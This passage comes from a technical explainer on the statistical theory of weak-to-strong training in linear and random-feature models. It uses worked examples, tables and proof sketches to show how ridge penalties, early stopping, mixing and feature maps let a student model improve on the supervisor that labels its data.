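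The unpenalized supervisor in the first row is worse than predicting zero for every input, so even crude shrinkage helps. As the supervisor's penalty approaches the optimum, the range of useful student penalties narrows, and it disappears earlier for the student with fewer pseudo-labels. The range is a poor guide to the size of the gain. At λ_t = 0.2, the best student with 416 pseudo-labels has a penalty of about 0.5 and a risk of 0.70, far above the optimally penalized supervisor's 0.53.

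Moniri and Hassani also plot the student's error against γ_t, with γ_s fixed at 0.1. When the supervisor is unpenalized, the student's error peaks at γ_t = 1, where the supervisor has as many examples as dimensions and fits the most noise. A student with a fixed penalty has the same peak because it only reduces the supervisor's noise by a roughly constant factor. The student's error is still non-monotone in γ_t when the supervisor uses 15% of its optimal penalty. With the full optimal penalty, both the peak and the gain disappear.

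The Gaussian assumption is probably not important. In the published version, Moniri and Hassani use a standard replacement technique to argue that the limit depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs, although they leave a full treatment to future work. Isotropy matters more, because it allows the four averages to summarize everything.

### When the supervisor is over-regularized

If λ_t is greater than σ²γ_t, the supervisor's coefficients are too small and the overshoot B is negative. Both terms of the gain are then negative for any positive λ_s.

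With unlimited pseudo-labels, the best student penalty is λ_s = ρ for every supervisor, and ρ is negative when the supervisor is over-regularized. In the earlier example with σ² = 1 and γ_t = 1/3, a supervisor with a penalty of 1, three times the optimum, has an excess risk of 0.391. A student with λ_s = 0.33 multiplies the supervisor's coefficients by 0.75 and raises the risk to 0.485, while one with λ_s = −0.33 multiplies them by 1.49 and lowers it to 0.317. The failure in case 1 of Theorem 5 is therefore due to the ban on negative penalties.

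Negative ridge penalties are unusual, but they are well defined if they are smaller in size than the smallest sample variance, and they have uses in ordinary regression. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, note that the optimal penalty can be zero or negative in some high-dimensional problems. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) describes a case close to the student's. Adding noise has the same effect as a ridge penalty, so if the noise has already shrunk the coefficients too far, the best additional penalty may be negative. A student could also enlarge the useful coefficients by penalizing some directions less than others, but that would change the feature map.

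Combining the two models can also enlarge coefficients. Dang and colleagues study self-distillation in which the student also sees the true labels, and they allow the weight ξ on the supervisor's predictions to be any real number. They prove that the best ξ is positive when a larger supervisor penalty would lower the risk, and negative when a smaller one would. The mixture is the supervisor moved a distance ξ towards a student trained only on its predictions. That student is a shrunken version of the supervisor, so a negative ξ undoes shrinkage by moving away from it.

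Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, extend this to fresh inputs. The student trains only on pseudo-labels, and the final predictor is (1 − ξ)f_t + ξf_s, where f_t and f_s are the supervisor's and student's functions. With isotropic inputs, they prove that the best mixture improves on the supervisor at every positive λ_t except λ_t*, whatever positive penalty the student uses. The size of the improvement can be worked out from the four quantities above. Mixing multiplies the student's cut by ξ, so the gain becomes 2ξc₁B − ξ²c₂(A + B). Its maximum over ξ is

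best gain from mixing = (c₁²/c₂) · B²/(A + B)

This is positive whether the supervisor overshoots or undershoots. The factor c₁²/c₂ is 1 when the student cuts all directions equally and smaller otherwise.

That factor also explains one of their odder findings, that with fixed penalties, more pseudo-labels can make the best mixture worse. A student with very many pseudo-labels cuts all directions by nearly the same fraction. A student with very few predicts almost zero everywhere, which is also an equal cut, and mixing the supervisor with zero only rescales it. The cuts are least equal somewhere between these extremes.

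Choosing ξ is difficult because, as Dang and colleagues show, the supervisor's predictions and unlabelled inputs cannot determine the best value. The student's data would be the same if the true function were exactly f_t, which makes the best ξ 0, or exactly f_s, which makes it 1. They propose using a small set of true labels to estimate each model's mean squared error and the mean product of their errors. The estimate becomes accurate as this set grows, regardless of the number of dimensions.

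The same objection applies to an ordinary ridge student. If the supervisor is perfect, the best λ_s is zero, and no amount of pseudo-labelled data can rule out a perfect supervisor. Theorem 5 shows that a good penalty exists, but finding it requires either some true labels or outside knowledge, such as the noise level and the supervisor's sample size.

### Unequal variances and the rate of improvement

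With isotropic inputs, the student's penalty can do little more than rescale the supervisor. When the variances are unequal, it also shrinks low-variance directions more than others, which helps if the signal lies mostly in the high-variance ones. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this can matter when supervisor and student each apply ridge regression to their own set of fixed random features. It examines how quickly each model's error falls as the supervisor's number of true labels grows, when the numbers of features, the number of pseudo-labels and both penalties scale as powers of that number.

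The analysis assumes that the kth direction has variance k^(−α) and that the true function's coefficient there is k^(−(1+2αr)/2), so a larger r means the signal is more concentrated in the high-variance directions. With noisy labels, an optimally tuned supervisor's error falls as n_t^(−κ), where κ = 2αr′/(1 + 2αr′) and r′ is the smaller of r and 1. For α = 2 and r = 1/2, κ is 2/3, so eight times as many labels cut the error to a quarter. The best possible student has the same κ. A badly tuned supervisor can do much worse, because if it effectively fits n_t^z directions, its noise error falls only as n_t^(−(1−z)) and does not fall at all when z = 1. If a student fits fewer directions, n_t^(z′) with z′ < z, and has enough pseudo-labels, its noise error can fall faster, as n_t^(−(1−z′)).

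The student therefore cannot improve on the rate of an optimally tuned supervisor. This agrees with the posterior-mean argument but is weaker, since a student with the same rate could still have a lower error by a constant factor.

If the supervisor is badly tuned and noise dominates its error, a student with suitable settings can always achieve a better rate. It can even reach the optimal rate when the supervisor's error does not fall with more data. As in the simplest case, the student discards noise that the supervisor should not have fitted, but here the benefit grows with the amount of data. The penalty seems important here. Wu, Chen and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Ildiz and colleagues on ridgeless linear regression, where training on a supervisor's labels could lower the error but not improve its rate.

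The student can also achieve a better rate in some cases where noise is not the main problem, including with noise-free labels. In these cases, most of the supervisor's error comes from having too few random features, the source of error that Medvedev and colleagues studied. The student must have more features than the supervisor, and r must be greater than 1/2. If both models have practically unlimited features, the student can gain only by reducing noise.

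When pseudo-labels are practically unlimited, the student needs fewer features than the supervisor to achieve a better rate. Wu, Chen and colleagues add the student's penalty to the sum of squared errors, not the average. That sum grows with the number of pseudo-labels until the penalty no longer affects the rate, so the student has to be regularized by its number of features instead.

Simulations with 20,000 dimensions, averaged over 25 runs, closely matched the predicted rates. In one, a supervisor dominated by noise did not improve with more labels, while a well-tuned student reached the optimal rate. In another, the labels had no noise, and two of three students improved faster than the supervisor. When the supervisor was optimally tuned, no student improved faster than it did. This agreement is useful evidence because the proof is incomplete in one respect. The predicted rates are for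 a formula that approximates the student's error, and when that error is small, the proven bound on the difference between the two can be larger than the error itself. Wu, Chen and colleagues conjecture that a tighter bound holds.

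## How does shorter training produce a gain?

A student that stops training early has learned its supervisor's function well in the high-variance directions but little of it in the low-variance ones. If the supervisor's errors lie mostly in the low-variance directions, the student learns few of them. Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty, but it separates high-variance directions from low-variance ones more sharply.

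### The early-stopping filter

The student starts with every coefficient at zero and follows the gradient of its squared error on the pseudo-labels xᵀβ_t. With unlimited pseudo-labelled inputs, its coefficients obey

dβ/dτ = V(β_t − β)

where V is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each principal direction of V evolves separately. In a direction with variance v, let b be the student's coefficient and b_t the supervisor's. The gap between them shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size:

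d(b_t − b)/dτ = −v(b_t − b)

The gap at time τ is therefore b_t exp(−vτ), and the student has learned

b = (1 − exp(−vτ)) b_t

Learning half of a coefficient takes a time of 0.69/v, where v is the variance along that direction, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as long. Medvedev and colleagues derive the same filter for infinitely wide networks with a random first layer, where the directions are functions of the input.

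A ridge student with λ = 1/τ keeps the fraction vτ/(1 + vτ) instead. The two filters compare as follows:

| vτ | Ridge keeps | Early stopping keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99995 |

In weak directions, ridge and early stopping both keep a fraction of about vτ. In strong directions, the fraction left out falls exponentially under early stopping but only as 1/(1 + vτ) under ridge. Ali and colleagues show that early stopping always keeps between 1 and 1.30 times as much as the matching ridge filter. Squaring 1.30 gives their bound of 1.69 on the ratio of the errors. They also show that early stopping is exactly equivalent to ridge regression with a separate penalty v/(exp(vτ) − 1) for each direction. At τ = 5, that penalty is 0.007 for a direction with variance 1 and 0.195 for one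 with variance 0.01.

If the inputs are isotropic and unlimited, the ridge and early-stopping filters are interchangeable, because each multiplies all the coefficients by a single number. In the earlier example with γ_t = 1/3, the best ridge student had a penalty of 0.5, and a student that stops training at τ = 1.10 has the same coefficients. Early stopping can therefore do something ridge can't only when the input variances differ.

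### An example with two directions

Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 1 and 0.01, and the target equals the first input. The supervisor has the first coefficient right but has fitted noise in the second, which gives it an excess risk of 0.10. A student that stops at τ = 5 learns 0.993 of the supervisor's first coefficient and 0.049 of its second. Reproducing the supervisor's noise adds 0.10 × 0.049², or about 0.0002, to the student's excess risk, and the unlearned part of the first coefficient adds about 0.00005, for a total of about 0.0003.

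The matching ridge student, with λ = 0.2, removes just as much of the noise but also loses a sixth of the signal coefficient, giving an excess risk of 0.028. The best penalty, about 0.05, still leaves an excess risk of 0.005, nearly 18 times that of the early-stopped student.

The result reverses if the weak direction carries signal. Suppose the truth also has a component in that direction, that missing it entirely would add 0.10 to excess risk, and that the supervisor has learned it perfectly. The student misses 95% of that coefficient, so its excess risk from this direction is 0.090, while the supervisor's is zero.

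Usually a direction contains some of both. Let S be the risk of leaving out the signal in one direction, let E be the supervisor's error there, and assume that the error is unrelated to the signal. A student that keeps a fraction k of the supervisor's coefficient has an average error in that direction of

(1 − k)²S + k²E

If the student keeps a fraction k of what the supervisor learned in a direction, its error there is less than the supervisor's error E when S/E is below (1 + k)/(1 − k), where S is the signal in that direction. For k = 0.049 the limit is 1.10, so nearly dropping a direction helps only if the supervisor's error there is about as large as the signal or larger. The best fraction to keep is S/(S + E). A single stopping time sets k for every direction, so it can be close to the best choice everywhere only if the ratio of signal to error is higher in directions with more variance.

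### Early stopping and ridge on true labels

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compare gradient descent, the sharper filter, with ridge regression when both train on true labels. They prove that, under mild conditions on the inputs and the signal-to-noise ratio, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor. On some problems, ridge is worse by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even with the best penalty.

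Those problems have signals concentrated in the strongest directions. In the power-law model of the previous section, where the kth direction has variance k^(−α) and r measures how concentrated the signal is, ridge stops benefiting from extra concentration once r exceeds 1, while early stopping continues to benefit. For α = 2 and r = 2, the error of ridge falls as n^(−0.80) and that of early stopping as n^(−0.89).

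The ranking changes when the signal is spread evenly. Under the isotropic prior on β*, ridge with the right penalty is the posterior mean, so early stopping cannot do better on average. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds settings where ridge with an optimal penalty can come close to full statistical efficiency but optimal early stopping cannot. But the difference is small. Ali and colleagues prove that the best early-stopped error is at most 1.22 times the best ridge error in this setting, and in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 dimensions the ratio was 1.004.

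### A supervisor with too few features

The supervisor in the two-direction example fitted label noise. In the random-feature setting of Medvedev and colleagues, the supervisor's errors come instead from having too few features. It fits the truth as well as its M random features allow. The student has infinitely many features of the same kind and stops training early.

A short calculation shows why this supervisor's errors are easy to remove. Write f* for the truth, f_t for the supervisor's function and R_t for its excess risk, and scale the truth so that predicting zero has an error of 1. A least-squares fit is uncorrelated with its own error, so ⟨f_t, f* − f_t⟩ = 0, and therefore

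⟨f_t, f*⟩ = ‖f_t‖² = 1 − R_t

Suppose the truth is a single input, x₁, with variance 1. The supervisor's coefficient on x₁ is then 1 − R_t, and its error in that direction is R_t². The rest of its error, R_t − R_t², lies in directions where the truth is zero, which a student can drop without losing any signal. If R_t is 0.03, these directions contain 97% of the supervisor's error. A student that keeps the supervisor's coefficient on x₁ and drops all the other directions has an error of R_t².

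Early stopping comes close to this ideal if the other directions have much lower variance. In the main theorem for linear networks, the true function depends on k inputs with variance 1, and each of the other M^(3/2) inputs has variance 1/M. The student stops training at a time of order log M. With probability at least 0.99, its excess risk is at most of order kR_t², ignoring logarithmic factors.

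For M = 1,024 and k = 1, the supervisor's error is about 1/(1 + √M), or 0.030. Applying the filter gives the student's error at different stopping times:

| Stopping time τ | Student's excess risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.0062 |
| 10 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 |

At τ = 1 the student has learned too little of the signal and is worse than its supervisor. By τ = 10 it has learned the signal and almost none of the noise. Training can stop well after that and still produce a gain, because the weak directions take about a hundred times longer to learn. At convergence the student has copied the supervisor, so there is no gain.

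Medvedev and colleagues simulated this design with supervisors of 128 to 4,096 features and fitted the curve R_s = 1.12 R_t^2.03, where R_s is the student's lowest error and R_t is the supervisor's error. At R_t = 0.03 the curve gives 0.0009, the same as the calculation above. They computed the student from the filter formula instead of training it, so the simulations test where the supervisor's errors fall but not whether a trained student behaves like the filter.

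Both errors shrink to zero in that theorem as M grows. A companion theorem holds the supervisor's error roughly constant while the number of dimensions increases, and guarantees that R_s is at most 100R_t², which ensures a gain only when R_t is below 0.01. The factor of 100 looks very loose, since the calculation above gives a value close to 1.

Results for ReLU networks were initially weaker. When the true function is an even polynomial, Medvedev and colleagues proved an exponent of about 1.49, assuming that the features behave like Gaussian variables. In their simulations, which did train a wide student, the fitted exponents were higher, at 1.55, 1.85 and 1.90 for inputs with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions. They attribute the gain to the student's size, although an equally large student that trains to convergence gains nothing.

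### Why the student cannot beat the square

The quadratic improvement is essentially the largest possible for models of this kind. Medvedev and colleagues prove this from one condition, which they call shrinkage optimality. A trained model meets it if multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1 would not bring it closer to the function it was trained to fit. An early-stopped student meets the condition because its coefficient in each direction is between zero and the supervisor's, so scaling the student down moves it further from the supervisor. The condition also holds for a model that minimizes expected error plus a convex penalty that is smallest at zero, such as a ridge penalty.

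The proof is geometric:

1. If scaling down the student's function f_s cannot improve its fit to f_t, then ⟨f_s, f_t − f_s⟩ ≥ 0. Rearranging this gives ‖f_s − f_t/2‖ ≤ ‖f_t‖/2, so the student lies in a ball centered halfway between zero and the supervisor.
2. For a least-squares supervisor, ‖f_t‖² = 1 − R_t, so the radius of the ball is ½√(1 − R_t).
3. Since f* − f_t is at right angles to f_t, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance from the truth to the center of the ball as ½√(1 + 3R_t).
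4. The student can be no closer to the truth than the difference between these two lengths:

   R_s ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3R_t) − √(1 − R_t))² ≥ ¾R_t²

For small R_t, the middle expression is close to R_t². If the supervisor's error is 0.5, the student's is at least 0.19, and if it is 0.9, the student's is at least 0.65. A supervisor that is barely better than predicting zero therefore cannot train a good student. A similar limit applies to a chain of students, each learning from the one before. No student's function can be larger than its predecessor's, so every error in the chain is at least R_t²/4.

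The bound holds for any student features, including pretrained ones. However, it assumes that the student starts from zero, so it does not cover fine-tuning from a pretrained function.

The supervisor must also satisfy the condition, and one that has fitted noise may not. In the two-direction example, multiplying the supervisor's output by 0.91 would bring it closer to the truth. The supervisor's excess risk was 0.10, and its student's was 0.0003, far below the square of the supervisor's (0.01). The quadratic limit therefore applies to supervisors that lack capacity, and a student can improve much more on a supervisor that has overfitted.

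### A supervisor that trained for too long

Wu, Zhang and colleagues study overfitted supervisors when the supervisor and student both train by one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for one update. Training time is then the number of examples multiplied by the step size, so adding pseudo-labels lengthens training unless the step size shrinks to compensate.

Their main theorem bounds the student's error by dividing the directions into two groups. For any δ below 1/2, a direction counts as learned if its variance is above δ log₂(n)/(4γn), where n is the number of pseudo-labels and γ is the student's initial step size. The bound includes all of the supervisor's error in the learned directions, but only a fraction 4δ² of it in the others, which is 4% for δ = 0.1. As with the exponential filter, a student that has learned a small fraction of a coefficient inherits the square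 of that fraction of the error. The bound also includes any signal the student has missed and its own sampling error, which it can reduce by using more pseudo-labels and smaller steps.

A student with enough pseudo-labels is guaranteed a lower expected error than its supervisor if both models can represent the truth and the signal is low-dimensional, meaning that it lies entirely in the first k† directions, ordered by variance. Every error beyond those directions is then pure noise.

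The size of the gain depends on how many directions, k, count as learned. Suppose the supervisor has N true labels, and the variances of the supervisor's and student's features fall as k^(−α_t) and k^(−α_s). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

k/N + (k†/k)^(2α_s) · N^(1/α_t − 1)

The first term is noise copied in the learned directions, and the second is damped noise in the rest. Their sum is smallest when k is about

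k†^(2α_s/(2α_s + 1)) · N^(1/(α_t(2α_s + 1)))

Wu, Zhang and colleagues treat this balance as the optimal stopping point. (Their theorem gives the expression as a number of pseudo-labels, but minimizing the bound gives it as a number of directions.) For example, if N = 10,000, k† = 10, α_t = 2 and α_s = 1.5, the supervisor has learned about 100 directions, only 10 of which contain signal, and the balance is at about 18 directions. Ignoring constants, the supervisor's error is about 0.01 and the bound for the student is about 0.004.

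The student can probably do better than this, because the bound damps all the unlearned directions equally, while the real filter suppresses the weakest ones far more. If the student trains just long enough to learn the k† signal directions, summing the exponential filter over all directions gives a noise error of order k†/N, again ignoring logarithms, or about 0.001 in the example. The paper's bound for direct training gives the same order for a supervisor whose step size is small enough that it also learns only the signal directions. As with ridge penalties, the student is compensating for a supervisor that could have been trained better.

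As expected, in the curves calculated for truths with between 1 and 50 nonzero coefficients, the error was lowest partway through training, and stopping early mattered most when the truth had few nonzero coefficients. The theory was also applied to self-distillation, where both models have the same architecture, and to vision models.

### How long the useful window lasts

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the student's error at every stopping time in the noise-free setting of Medvedev and colleagues. The formulas depend on ν, the variance at the edge of the supervisor's capacity. Roughly M directions have variance above ν, and the supervisor can represent little outside them. On average over its random features, the supervisor keeps a fraction v/(v + ν) of the truth in a direction of variance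 v, as if it had a ridge penalty of ν.

The student's error has two parts. One is the squared bias, from the truth that the average student still lacks. In a direction of variance v, the missing fraction is

1 − (1 − exp(−vτ)) · v/(v + ν)

which falls as training continues. The other is the variance that the student inherits from the supervisor's random choice of features, which rises. Most of the supervisor's error lies in directions with a variance near ν, and the student needs a time of about 1/ν to learn them. Stopping early works well if the student can learn the signal long before then.

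Functions on a sphere can be built from spherical harmonics, which are polynomials that vary faster as their degree increases. For ReLU networks, the complexity of the true function is measured by its degree. With d-dimensional inputs, a student needs training time of order d^(k+1), up to a logarithmic factor, to learn the degree-k part of its supervisor's function. A supervisor with d^a features can represent degrees below a.

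If the truth has a single degree k₀ and a is above k₀, the supervisor's error is of order d^(−(a − k₀)). With the right stopping time, the student's error is of the order of that error squared. This exponent of 2 closes the gap left by the earlier exponent of 1.49, and the result also holds for a wide range of other activation functions. Oliveira and Paquette also show that no stopping time can do better than the square, for any truth.

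Their results for other stopping times show how much precision is needed. Take a truth of degree 2 and a supervisor with d⁸ features, whose error is of order d^(−6):

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Order of the student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | d^(−12) |
| 4 | d^(−12) |
| 6 | d^(−10) |
| 8 | d^(−6) |

If training stops too soon, the student performs very poorly because it has not yet learned the signal. Training somewhat too long has no effect on the gain at first, but the gain then shrinks and disappears once the student reaches the limit of the supervisor's capacity.

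The case is harder when the true function has parts of several degrees, because the student learns each part at a different time. If the supervisor can represent every part, the student's error is still smaller than the supervisor's by a power of d when training stops anywhere between the highest degree in the true function and the limit of the supervisor's capacity. If training stops before the highest degree, the student's error is smaller by a power of d only when the signal it has not learned is negligible compared with the supervisor's error.

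Two examples combine a large degree-2 part with a small degree-4 part. In the first, the supervisor has d³ features and cannot represent the degree-4 part, whose share of the signal is of order 1/d. The supervisor's error and the student's lowest error at any stopping time are then both of order 1/d, so the gain is at most a constant factor even though the supervisor's error is low. In the second, the supervisor has d⁵ features and can represent both parts, and the degree-4 share is of order d^(−5). By the time the student learns the degree-4 part, it is also copying the supervisor's degree-4 errors on the main signal. The supervisor's error is of order d^(−3) and the student's lowest error is of order d^(−5), so the student's error scales as the supervisor's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2.

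These results assume an infinitely wide student. They hold exactly for formulas that approximate the networks' errors, but Oliveira and Paquette have not proved that the approximation holds for two-stage training. In their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions, the formulas closely matched the measured errors.

Early stopping can also help outside linear models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with enough data, a nonlinear student can reach a point in training where it fits all the correct pseudo-labels and none of the flipped ones. It then predicts the true label for every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong.

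Choosing a good stopping time, like choosing a good ridge penalty, requires some true labels or outside knowledge. In the linear model with ample inputs, the student's error on held-out pseudo-labels falls throughout training, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

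## What does a different feature map add?

Ridge penalties and early stopping shrink the fit most along the directions in which the inputs vary least, whether or not those directions matter for the task. A different feature map changes which directions are shrunk most in the student, by rescaling features or leaving some out. If the map suits the task, the student can improve even on an optimally tuned supervisor, because the map contains information that the supervisor did not have.

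### Rescaling features changes the penalty

Suppose the student trains on rescaled inputs Γx, where Γ is a symmetric, invertible matrix. Its prediction is (Γx)ᵀα, and ridge regression adds the penalty λ‖α‖². Setting β = Γα turns the prediction back into xᵀβ, and the training objective becomes

(1/n) Σ (y − xᵀβ)² + λ‖Γ⁻¹β‖²

Ridge regression on Γx is therefore the same as ridge regression on x with unequal penalties, which statisticians call weighted ridge regression. Stretching one feature by a factor g divides the penalty on its coefficient by g². With early stopping, the same stretch makes the student learn that coefficient g² times as fast. In a direction of variance v, the student keeps these fractions of the supervisor's coefficient:

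- Ridge: g²v/(g²v + λ)
- Early stopping: 1 − exp(−g²vτ)

A different feature map can let a student beat its supervisor when the student's inputs vary least in the direction that carries the signal. In the earlier example, the input variances are 1 and 0.1, the true coefficients are (0, 1), and the supervisor's coefficients are (0.32, 1), which give it an excess risk of 0.10. A plain ridge student with λ_s = 1 halves the noise coefficient but keeps only 9% of the signal, so its excess risk is 0.108. If the student first stretches the second input by a factor of 10, the same penalty still halves the noise but keeps 91% of the signal, and the excess risk falls to 0.026.

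An invertible rescaling affects the student only if there is a penalty, training stops early, or there are fewer inputs than dimensions. Setting λ to zero removes the only term that contains Γ, so an unpenalized student that trains to convergence on enough inputs still copies its supervisor. With fewer inputs than dimensions, many sets of coefficients fit the labels, and the unpenalized student ends up with the one that has the smallest ‖Γ⁻¹β‖.

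The feature map also affects which penalty is best, so a penalty that suits one feature map may be harmful with another. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) studies ordinary training on true labels with more coefficients than examples. Even when the labels contain no noise, some shrinkage helps if the signal lies mostly in low-variance directions, but if it lies mostly in high-variance directions, shrinkage only adds bias and the best penalty can be negative.

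### Dropping features

A feature map that deletes directions is not invertible, and it changes the student's answers even with no penalty and unlimited pseudo-labels. The student then learns the projection of the supervisor's function onto the functions the student can express.

For example, suppose two inputs are isotropic, the true coefficients are (1, 0), and the supervisor has learned (1, 0.5), which gives it an excess risk of 0.25. The student has a single feature, a direction at angle θ to the true one. Projecting the supervisor's coefficients onto that direction gives

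gain = 0.25 − 1.25 sin²θ

Having fewer features helps the student only if they are close to the right ones. At θ = 0, the student removes all of the supervisor's error. The gain falls to zero at about 27 degrees, and at 45 degrees the student's excess risk is 0.625, two and a half times the supervisor's.

A limited set of random features can filter errors in a similar way. In the random-feature model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, how much supervisor error the student inherits depends on whichever it has fewer of, features or pseudo-labels.

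### Beating an optimally tuned supervisor

Moniri and Hassani model a pretrained student as one whose feature map singles out a useful direction. The supervisor uses plain ridge regression, and the student uses weighted ridge regression with

Γ = I + d β̂β̂ᵀ

Here β̂ is a direction that the student learned in pretraining, and ζ is the size of its correlation with the true coefficients β*, from 0 to 1. If β̂ has length 1, Γ stretches that direction by a factor of d + 1 and leaves the others unchanged. With d = 500, this divides the penalty along β̂ by about 250,000, so the student hardly shrinks its estimate in that direction.

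Their Theorem 8 states that the student's test error minus the supervisor's converges to

Δ − ζ²Δ_Γ

where Δ is the difference for a plain ridge student, from Theorem 4. In terms of the supervisor's alignment A and the averages c₁ and c₂ of the student's cut and its square, all used earlier for plain ridge, the new term is

Δ_Γ = 2c₁A(1 − A) + c₂A²

This is never negative. Multiplied by ζ², it is the extra error a plain ridge student would have added along β̂. The true coefficient in that direction is ζ, and the supervisor's is about ζA, which is already too small. The weighted student avoids shrinking it further, which would increase the error.

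The same reasoning explains how the student can improve on a supervisor with the optimal penalty. Such a supervisor has no overshoot on average, but its coefficient along β̂ is too small and its coefficients in the remaining directions are too large, because those directions contain only a fraction 1 − ζ² of the signal but nearly all the noise. A plain ridge student would shrink every coefficient, whereas the weighted student shrinks only those that are too large.

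The earlier proof that no student can beat the optimal supervisor does not apply, because β̂ provides information about β*. In 500 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.04 with β*, so a high ζ requires a source of information about β*, such as pretraining on related tasks.

Moniri and Hassani simulated this case with 500 dimensions, 2,000 true labels, 2,000 pseudo-labels, a noise variance of 1 and the supervisor's optimal penalty of 0.25. They ran one trial for each setting, and the results closely followed the formula. The table gives the formula's values for their four correlations. The last column gives the excess risk of a supervisor with the student's feature map and the best penalty for it.

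| ζ | Best student penalty | Student's excess risk | Student penalties that give a gain | Supervisor with the student's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.236 | None | 0.236 |
| 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.225 | Below 0.35 | 0.192 |
| 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.173 | Below about 17 | 0.119 |
| 0.98 | 6.6 | 0.089 | Any | 0.034 |

The actual supervisor's excess risk is 0.236 in every row. The student improves as ζ rises but remains well behind a supervisor with the same features. Of the student's remaining error of 0.089 at ζ = 0.98, 0.054 comes from the supervisor's undersized coefficient along β̂, and no positive penalty can reverse that shrinkage.

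Moniri and Hassani's formula gives some gain for every positive ζ as long as the student has more inputs than dimensions, because a very small penalty does almost no harm. Their conclusion that a weakly correlated direction never helps is therefore not strictly true. But the best gain at ζ = 0.68 is only about 5% of the supervisor's excess risk, and it shrinks quickly at lower correlations.

With fewer inputs than dimensions, gains require ζ to exceed a threshold, which is about 0.84 for a student with 416 pseudo-labels and the same optimal supervisor. Moniri and Hassani simulated this case with ζ = 0.88 and found gains, even with some over-regularized supervisors.

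A feature map can also change during training. Moniri and Hassani study a nonlinear model in which two-layer networks take one gradient step on their first-layer weights. The true function combines an easy component and a hard one, each of which depends on a single direction of the input. The supervisor starts from random weights and learns only the easy direction. The student's pretrained weights already align with the hard direction, and after one step on the supervisor's pseudo-labels they align with both. They prove this alignment but not a lower test error, and further training on the pseudo-labels could erase the student's alignment with the hard direction.

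### When supervisor and student use different features

Moniri and Hassani's student has one special feature and otherwise sees the same inputs as its supervisor. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) consider models whose features may have little in common. In their example, one model might identify a car's brand in a photograph from the logo and another from the shape of the body, and either can be enough.

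In the paper's main analysis, both models train without a penalty. The supervisor's features span d_t dimensions (written d_w there) and the student's span d_s. Their overlap k is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces. If the models share some directions exactly and their other directions are perpendicular, k is the number of shared directions.

Dong and colleagues assume that both models can represent the truth almost perfectly, so that nearly all the error comes from label noise with variance σ². For Gaussian features, the student's error from this source is

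σ²/(n_t − d_t − 1) · [k + (d_s/n_s)(d_t − k)]

The formula follows from dividing the supervisor's fitted noise into two parts:

1. On a new input, the supervisor's fitted noise has an expected size of σ²/(n_t − d_t − 1) for each of its d_t directions.
2. The student can express the noise in the k overlapping directions. This noise affects the pseudo-labels in the same way on every input, so the student copies it in full however many pseudo-labels it has.
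3. The noise in the other d_t − k directions is unrelated to every feature the student has. To the student, it looks like random label noise, too high on some inputs and too low on others.
4. Fitting d_s coefficients to n_s labels absorbs only a fraction d_s/n_s of such noise, which approaches zero as the number of pseudo-labels grows.

In the third step, the supervisor's errors average out because the student is trained on many different inputs and its own features don't predict the sign of the error. Relabelling the same input would not average them out, because the supervisor is a fixed function and would make the same error each time.

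As an example, take d_t = 200, d_s = 100, σ² = 1 and 1,201 true labels, which makes the denominator 1,000. On new inputs, the supervisor's error is 200/1,000, or 0.200. The formula gives the following errors for the student:

| Overlap k | 2,000 pseudo-labels | 10,000 pseudo-labels | Unlimited pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0195 | 0.0119 | 0.0100 |
| 90 | 0.0955 | 0.0911 | 0.0900 |
| 100 | 0.1050 | 0.1010 | 0.1000 |

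In the last row, the student's features are a subset of the supervisor's. The student still gains, but only because it has half as many directions in which to fit noise. With an overlap of 10, most of the benefit comes from the student having different features from the supervisor.

The student with the small overlap also does better than if it had trained directly on the 1,201 true labels, which would give an error of about 0.091. This depends on the strong assumption that both models can represent the truth. Since they share only 10 directions, the truth must then lie in those 10. Neither model alone identifies these directions, but training the student on the supervisor's labels discards almost everything outside them, so the student's feature map again provides information about the task.

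The student does not have to be the better model for a gain to occur. If both models have 100 dimensions and can represent the truth, either could supervise the other and produce a gain.

The published comparison is slightly uneven. Dong and colleagues give the supervisor's error on its own training inputs, which is σ²d_t/n_t, or 0.167 in the example. This is lower than its error on new inputs, so their comparison requires a minimum number of true labels that a like-for-like comparison does not. The student's formula likewise gives its error on its own pseudo-labelled inputs. On new inputs, d_s/n_s becomes d_s/(n_s − d_s − 1), which barely changes the numbers in the table.

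Dong and colleagues' synthetic experiments used these same dimensions and averaged 40 runs. The measured errors agreed with the theory at overlaps of both 10 and 90. The student could beat its supervisor in both cases, but it beat the same model trained directly on the supervisor's true labels only when the overlap was 10. When they reduced the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.0004, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

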